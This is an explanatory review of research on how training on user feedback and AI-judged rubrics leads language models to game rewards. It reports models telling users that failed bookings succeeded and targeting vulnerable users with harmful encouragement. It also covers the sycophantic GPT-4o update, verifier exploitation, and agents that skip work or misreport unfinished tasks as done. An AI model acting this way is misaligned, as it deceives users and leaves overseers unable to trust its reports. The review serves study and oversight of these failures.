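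The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds of training. It encouraged drug use and violence, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and endorsed extreme political opinions. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded. This is a clear case of deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it, because the user rates a result that looks better than it is.

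Real users aren't all so easily influenced, so the researchers varied the share of vulnerable users in the therapy setting. The prompt included background on each user. Some users seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the background identified them by a trait other than gullibility.

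A model can raise its overall approval by misleading only a small minority of users, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that encouragement gets a thumbs-up from 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of the others, while sober advice gets one from 30% of vulnerable users and 80% of the others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that always gives sober advice gets approval 79.0% of the time, and one that always encourages gets it 11.6% of the time. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users gets it 80.2% of the time. A smaller minority would shrink this advantage but never make targeting worse than giving everyone sober advice.

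Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four screening methods tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, screening stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to recognise this as harmful.

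Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the tests showed no difference from the original model. These tests don't contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they mostly measure how the model treats users who aren't vulnerable.

The researchers also let the trained models write out their reasoning before answering. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and some of this reasoning openly favoured manipulating users for their own benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, so this is weak evidence that the models had manipulative intentions.

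The main limitation is that no real person took part. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and they acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how common they are.

### What real users reward

Some evidence suggests that real users do reward conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.

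In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. This makes the premise of the simulations more plausible, but it doesn't show that training on the ratings caused the behaviour. Some of those users may also have wanted to defer to the assistant. The study did find a few people who sent messages the assistant had written and then regretted it, including one who said "it wasn't me".

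Meta has tested training a chatbot on real users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight training had given to hearts.

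| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The word "bye" became more common because people often leave a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The high-weight version had learned to produce a sign of a satisfying conversation instead of the conversation itself, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished.

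Most of the change was in tone, which became more cheerful, and many people may have liked that. Nothing in the test suggests that the chatbot deceived anyone. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The other users may have liked the change, disliked it or not noticed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A more serious version of this problem appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI's main product, which about 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

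The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), says that the company relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

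OpenAI's checks before release gave mixed results. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small user trial of the new model. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They mostly described this as a matter of tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it. The company released the update despite the testers' impressions because the users in the trial had liked it.

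By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

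The user trial was a poor check because it measured whether the model pleased users in the short term, which training had already rewarded. The expert testers came closest to providing an independent check.

The episode is strong evidence that a model can become harmfully agreeable while ordinary measures of user approval look good. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs ratings from the other changes. The origin of sycophancy is also disputed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that it arises mainly before preference training, when models learn to predict text and imitate example answers. Earlier training and the thumbs ratings could both have contributed in GPT-4o, since a late training signal can strengthen a tendency that earlier training produced.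 The paper adds that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions. In GPT-4o's case, OpenAI decided how much weight to give users' ratings.

### Training for buyers, voters and followers

In all these cases, the developers wanted something besides approval, but a company that trains a model to write advertisements may want only sales. *Moloch's Bargain* by El and Zou (2025) examined this situation. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two messages at a time and explained their choices.

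The researchers trained each model to produce the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the share of messages containing each kind before training and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
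|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description had not mentioned silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

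The effect looks larger in the paper's summary than in its table. The summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell by 28.9% in the same task. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the vote share figure comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen trained by the other method. Some of the increases are too small to be strong evidence on their own. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13.

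El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographics such as age and income instead of by personality. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but on average, disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that training for an audience's approval increases exaggeration and populist appeals is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it increases outright falsehood.

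The gains in persuasion carried over to people, at least in the one case the researchers tested. People chose the trained Llama model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56%, when asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. But the researchers didn't train on people's choices, and they note that real buyers can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. A simulated buyer never receives the product, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone.

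Here the seller gets exactly the result that training aimed for, and the buyer is worse off. If the goal were honest descriptions, correcting the buyers' mistakes would improve the training signal, but a seller who cares only about sales has little reason to want them corrected.

### Why paid raters and users create different incentives

A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's questions, and the model typically has no information about the rater. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, such as trusting a confident tone or testing programs with simple inputs. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, and some products also store information about them between conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a model can therefore learn different tactics for different people. The difference between raters and users is smaller when paid raters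 hold their own conversations with the model, because they then reveal information about themselves too.

Raters follow written guidelines and have no personal stake in the answer, but users often have one. A user who hopes to hear that a plan is wise may reward the answer that says so. Users may also rate advice before they can see how it works out.

Yet users know things that raters don't, such as what they were trying to do, and they may find out whether the code ran or the recipe worked. Han and colleagues argue that guidelines written by researchers can miss what ordinary users care about. They also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. This is only a correlation, and people may return to a product that isn't good for them, but it suggests that hearts measure more than a passing reaction.

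These differences suggest that users should be easier for models to manipulate than paid raters, but no experiment has compared the two directly. Williams and colleagues argued that because raters are harder to game, the human study by Wen and colleagues probably gave a conservative estimate of the effect on real users. Faults have since been found in the study's reading task, so that argument now depends mainly on the results from the ten students who judged programs.

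## What goes wrong when an AI judge grades against a rubric?

Human raters tend to give too much credit for length, confidence and agreement. Rubrics should reduce these mistakes by making the judge check specific criteria instead of forming an overall impression. But the score can still mislead if the judge misreads a criterion and credits an answer that doesn't meet it, or if it applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important. The reward rises in both cases, and a better judge corrects only the misreadings.

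### From criteria to reward

In rubric-based training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. The verifier checks each answer against the question's weighted criteria, and its decisions determine the reward:

R = (total |w| of the criteria the answer gets right) / (total |w| of all criteria)

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group and makes the above-average answers more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues used this formula with groups of 16 answers. In another common version, an answer loses points for a fault but earns none for avoiding it.

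Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the first requires naming a drug and its dose. Answer A names the drug without the dose and meets only the second criterion, so it deserves 3/10, or 0.3. A lenient verifier that accepts the drug alone gives it (5 + 3)/10, or 0.8. Answer B states both the drug and the dose but meets neither of the other criteria, so it deserves and gets 0.5.

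If A and B are the only answers in the group, correct grading puts B 0.1 above the average and A 0.1 below it. The lenient verifier puts A 0.15 above the average and B 0.15 below it. Training then pushes the model away from B, the answer that included the dose. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes the same reversal for what it calls "Vacuous Credit", where a judge accepts a generic statement in place of the specific information or action the rubric requires.

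### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

To measure how often models exploit such leniency, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another. The runs otherwise had the same settings.

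The researchers had first compared these verifiers with their panel of three frontier models on the untrained model's answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of criteria in each subject. It costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak verifiers.

Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test questions. The researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. For example, if the new credits have a total weight of 200 and the panel unanimously rejects credits with a total weight of 80, the rate is 40%.

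| Training run | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | 4.8% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong verifier | 5.5% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. By the end of the medical run, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the model's latest apparent gains. With the strong verifier, the two rewards rose together.

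The rise in the exploitation rate under the weak verifier is better evidence of exploitation than the rate's level. New credits include many borderline cases, where verifiers make the most mistakes, so the rate would be above zero even if the model weren't exploiting anything. The rate also doesn't measure how much of the total reward is unearned. When the researchers repeated the weak-verifier medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave them higher scores, but the exploitation rate again climbed by about 25 percentage points.

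The decline also appeared on HealthBench, a separate public collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model trained against the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained against the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316.

These results come from one training run per setting, and the panel may share some of the verifiers' errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes a study in which training against judges that reason before scoring produced outputs that also fooled the stronger reference judge.

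### How verifiers misread criteria

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each one in a sentence that left out the subject matter, then sorted the explanations into three types.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the verifier accepted an answer that met only some of them, as with the drug and its missing dose. But the researchers had instructed the verifier to reject a criterion if any part was missing.

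In another 35%, the verifier gave the answer credit for something it didn't state. For instance, a criterion might require a recommendation and the reason for it, and the verifier would accept the recommendation alone because the reason seemed obvious.

In the remaining 29%, the verifier accepted an answer that gave a related idea or only mentioned the right topic. One real criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A verifier making this mistake might accept an answer that says only that pregnancy changes the blood.

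GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models' errors were divided among types in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign of fundamental limits in rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. That conclusion needs more evidence, because OpenAI made both verifiers and the model that explained their mistakes.

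### Why cheap verifiers sometimes work

Other results suggest that a verifier doesn't have to be especially accurate. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions using a range of verifiers, then had three frontier models score the results. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, as the verifier produced on average 95% of the improvement from the best verifier in each comparison. Grading with Gemma cost about 1% as much as grading with the frontier models.

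A verifier's agreement with the frontier models only roughly predicted how well it would train a model. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained against it scored 0.37 on health questions, compared with 0.46 for the one trained against Grok. Training against LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the frontier models, left the smallest model well below its starting score. So did using Qwen3 8B to grade a copy of itself, although it agreed with the frontier models fairly well.

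Agreement predicts so little partly because training depends on the pattern of a verifier's errors as well as their number. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows this with verifiers that accept wrong numerical answers within a set range of the right one. When the researchers halved the range so that it lay entirely on one side of the right answer, the verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but training with it produced worse models. The wrong answers it still accepted all erred in the same direction.

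Plesner and colleagues' results don't rule out the exploitation that Mahmoud and colleagues found. They didn't run a dedicated test for it, and their training lasted only about 100 steps. The weak-verifier medical run peaked on HealthBench at step 200, though steps in the two studies aren't strictly comparable. Their frontier models also graded against rubrics, so problems that the rubrics ignored could not show up in the scores.

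### A warning signal from the model itself

Tracking the exploitation rate is expensive because three frontier models must grade every test answer. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no outside judge.

They put the rubric in the prompt of the model being trained and had it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculated how probable the model found each answer with the rubric in its prompt and without it. The gap is the average of

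log p(answer, given the question) − log p(answer, given the question and rubric),

divided by the answer's length in tokens. It is normally negative, because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in view. As the model learns to write such answers without being shown the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

This works because a model already follows the rubric well when it can see it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric in its prompt. The weak-verifier run, which answered without the rubric, never got above 0.38. Answers written with the rubric are therefore a good target, and if the gap stops closing, the model has probably stopped getting closer to that target.

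The gap tracked the panel's reward, with a correlation between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four runs, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the weak-verifier runs, both peaked around the middle of training, while the verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer watching the gap would have known roughly when to stop training. But the gap measures only how well the model follows the rubric, so a developer can't use it to detect whether following the rubric makes answers worse.

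### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Following the rubric made answers worse, at least according to judges who weren't using it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained against the strong verifier. The three frontier models on the panel judged each pair with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

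The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only the completeness of answers, which was mostly what the rubrics rewarded. The researchers classified almost 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Another 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of correctness and avoidance criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

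The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to make more claims and more false claims. The proportion of false claims was about the same, but a patient reading these longer answers would still encounter more false statements.

This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might be wrong or rambling. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) sorted rubric failures by cause and found that the most common, accounting for about a third, was the lack of a penalty for wrong or unsafe content outside the criteria. In one task, the model had to assign diagnosis codes to a medical case. An answer could list a code for the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis, which the coding rules forbid, and still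 meet all four criteria, because the rubric only required the code to appear somewhere.

The judges had no rubric when they preferred the untrained model, but the researchers had told them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour a model that writes less. The preference was also weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the untrained model won about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. And the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties, so they haven't shown that the missing penalties caused the decline.

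Even here, a stronger verifier roughly halved the drop in overall quality in medicine and reduced it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. But judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model in all four runs, so fixing the verifier's misreadings wasn't enough.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

A rubric can also include the right criteria but combine them badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the scores for each criterion are added together, an answer can miss the one decision that matters and regain the points by meeting several easy criteria. Correctly judging whether a patient needs urgent care may earn no more points than reminding them to drink water, which is much easier for a model to do.

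The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics in the usual way. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria written for each question, the kind it had trained on. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which covered whether the answer got the main decision right for that user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

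The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculated the rewards. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted the reward by about one point, so the penalty for deleting the key advice was no larger than the variation from rewording.

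To test whether adding up scores for separate criteria caused the loss, the researchers grouped the criteria without changing their wording and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. Adding up criteria therefore seems to cause a substantial part of the damage in medicine, and length alone very little. The rest of the loss perhaps remained because an answer could still make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

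The same training improved creative and practical writing. Two AI judges from different companies, comparing pairs of texts without a rubric, nearly always preferred the trained model's writing. But in science, one judge preferred the trained model 99% of the time, while the other preferred the untrained model 90% of the time. So a judge without a rubric isn't a neutral standard of quality either, which is a reason for caution about the similar comparisons by Mahmoud and colleagues.

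Some proposed remedies change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs the rubric's weaknesses before training.

### What happens when researchers plant a bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has, when the model starts exploiting them, or what score an answer truly deserves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. One AI judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge looked only for a particular feature, and the reward was

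rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b was 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 otherwise. An answer could therefore gain as much from the feature as from half the rubric. The researchers called the rubric score clean, meaning only that it had no planted bonus. When two of them graded a sample themselves, their scores differed from the clean ones by 0.095 on average.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, answering health questions and following detailed instructions. For each task, they planted four biases, each in a separate run: towards certain words, towards warm or reassuring phrases, towards praise of the answer's own quality, and towards a fixed format such as a three-part structure.

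They dated the start of exploitation to the step where the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Because the cutoffs for both conditions are somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result. Six of the eight runs showed exploitation.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step where exploitation began | Final score on a related test |
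|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. If 20% of good answers and a third of poor ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.5, and the ratio would be 0.5. The real figures are close to these.

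Within each task, exploitation always started later when the ratio was lower. The researchers' explanation is that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training reinforces it along with them until it is common enough for the bonus to take over. When it mostly accompanies poor answers, the rubric score works against it. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, and the size of the bonus also mattered. On health questions, exploitation of the bias towards certain words began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

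Of the two runs without exploitation, one rewarded warm phrases in the instruction task and the other rewarded a fixed format in the health task. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced these features in those settings, so it seldom received the bonus and had little to learn from. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* likewise found that the effect of rewarding the wrong behaviour depended mainly on how common the behaviour was before training and how well it matched the true goal. The model produced warm phrases 99% of the time when instructed to, so lack of ability can't explain why they were missing. Exploitation might still have appeared with longer training.

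Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In every case except the fixed format, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. The format was also the hardest feature for the model to produce. When told to use it, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Exploiting the bonus reduced the model's real ability. On the health test, training without a planted bias raised the untrained model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Every model that exploited a planted bias scored below 47.4, and the self-praising one scored well below the untrained model. The loss was larger on the instruction test, where ordinary training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, but all three models that exploited a bias ended below 28.

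A general test could easily have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to varied requests, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias. The researchers suggest that the judge in that test may favor some of the same features.

### Detecting exploitation from training logs

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could identify when exploitation began. The agent received the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards from each training run, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and measured how often the suspected feature appeared at different training steps to narrow down when it became common.

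The best version detected exploitation in all six runs. On average, its estimate was 20 steps from the reference date. Four of its six estimates fell within the range of dates that the different cutoffs had produced, and the other two fell outside it by five and six steps. Each analysis cost about five cents. General-purpose coding agents given the same files also raised an alarm in every run, but their dates were less accurate. A simpler monitor, which read the model's reasoning at fixed steps and judged each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

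Comparing stages of training mattered because a friendly closing line looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it spreads to nearly all of the high-scoring ones. However, the test covered only runs in which the model had exploited a single planted bias. It doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run in which the model hadn't exploited the judge, or whether the agent could tell apart the many biases of an ordinary judge.

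### Rubrics for questions without a supported answer

Developers often have AI models write the rubrics too, which adds another source of error. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested such rubrics on 169 tasks where the supplied evidence doesn't support the kind of answer the question demands, so an honest answer has to point this out.

One task asks for a single percentage, with no hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials on preventing infection, and for hospital patients it is of very low certainty. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that there were no trials, but an absence of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such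 figure scored 36.

For each task, one model wrote a rubric from the question and evidence. An attacker model saw the rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. An AI judge then scored this answer and a prepared honest one. Qin and colleagues counted the rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and, according to a checker model, broke the task's rules about which claims the evidence supports. In the main results, the same model served as attacker and checker.

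Eleven models wrote rubrics for the same 150 tasks, and the share of rubrics that were exploitable ranged from 8% to 26% depending on the model. On 45 harder tasks, the range was 36% to 98%, but the researchers had chosen these tasks because earlier rubrics had failed on them. Rubrics based directly on each task's rules were never exploited on the harder tasks, partly because the checker used the same rules.

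The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of task. Rubrics written by three Claude models failed 52% to 60% of the time when the evidence was insufficient, but never when the question rested on a false premise. An AI model writing a rubric may recognise a contradiction in the evidence more easily than a gap.

Detailed rubrics weren't always harder to exploit than crude ones. On the difficult tasks, a generic rubric that demanded decisive answers and penalised hedging was exploitable 64% of the time, and seven of the 11 models had higher rates. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show an attacker which unsupported claim to make. When three of the models were told to reward faithful use of the evidence, their rates fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and only before correction for multiple comparisons.

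The rates depend heavily on the checker. When Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores and changed only the checker, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main results used Claude Opus 5, which gave the lowest rate. One of the researchers had agreed with its verdicts on 38 of 40 answers, but they couldn't establish which checker was most accurate, so the main results may be too low.

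The rubrics did better without an attacker. On 18 of the difficult tasks, a model that hadn't seen the rubric wrote five answers to each, and the researchers picked the highest-scoring one. The chosen answer was honest in all 13 tasks where at least one of the five was. In the other five tasks, every answer was dishonest.

Qin and colleagues did not train a model on these rubrics, so their results show which answers the rubrics would reward, but not whether training would make those answers more common. The planted-bias experiment suggests that the effect of training depends partly on how often a model already gives such answers. On five tasks, none of the answers were honest, which shows that a model readily gives such answers on some questions.

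## Do AI agents' code and reports look better than they are?

An AI agent can run commands and edit files for hours, producing far more work than a person has time to check. People therefore judge the work by the parts they can see, often the test results and the agent's final report, and either can look fine when the work has problems.

### What tests and reviewers each miss

A software test runs a program on a particular input and checks the result against the expected one. It can't detect faults that appear only on other inputs, or code that nobody will be able to maintain. Suppose a billing program crashes whenever a customer has no address on file. A change that skips those customers stops the crash and passes a test for it, but those customers never get a bill. A reviewer who knows what the program is for would probably object, but might overlook a change that makes the program take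 an hour on a long customer list. Running it once on such a list would reveal the problem.

In March 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR published a comparison of the two kinds of check. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that runs automated tests on each fix an agent proposes. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes for three of these projects. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

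The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

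Some of the rejected fixes worked less well than the tests indicated, because they broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions but may have worked, so the one-half figure doesn't measure how often code that passes its tests is broken. The gap was about as large when METR counted any fix the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so they weren't objecting only to finishing touches.

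METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that public models now succeed about half the time on some checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The March data contained weak evidence that test scores were rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, but it disappeared when METR included only the best models of their time.

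Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects often check one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's comparison, where maintainers examined fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one.

Evidence from late 2026 is less systematic. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes Apache DataFusion, an open-source data-processing project that Lamb helps to maintain. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom rather than the cause. Proposing a change used to take substantial effort, so a proposal was some evidence that its author cared about the project. It is much weaker evidence now that one account can open 12 proposals in under three hours. The backlog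 of open proposals rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. This account is an experienced maintainer's impression, not a count of faulty proposals, but it suggests that better models have not removed the need for review.

### Greenblatt's case that agents oversell their work

The students in the APPS programming experiment could read and run the code they judged, but many people who use agents read only the final report. In April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that these reports are often misleading. He wrote that on large or hard-to-check tasks, agents skipped parts of the work, claimed to have finished, and played down problems.

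In one of Greenblatt's examples, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported only that the task was done. This closely resembles the hidden installation error that Lang and colleagues analysed, except that this agent left the errors out of its report instead of suppressing them.

In another example, Claude Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to "async" code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something. The agent wrote async versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested code that hadn't changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

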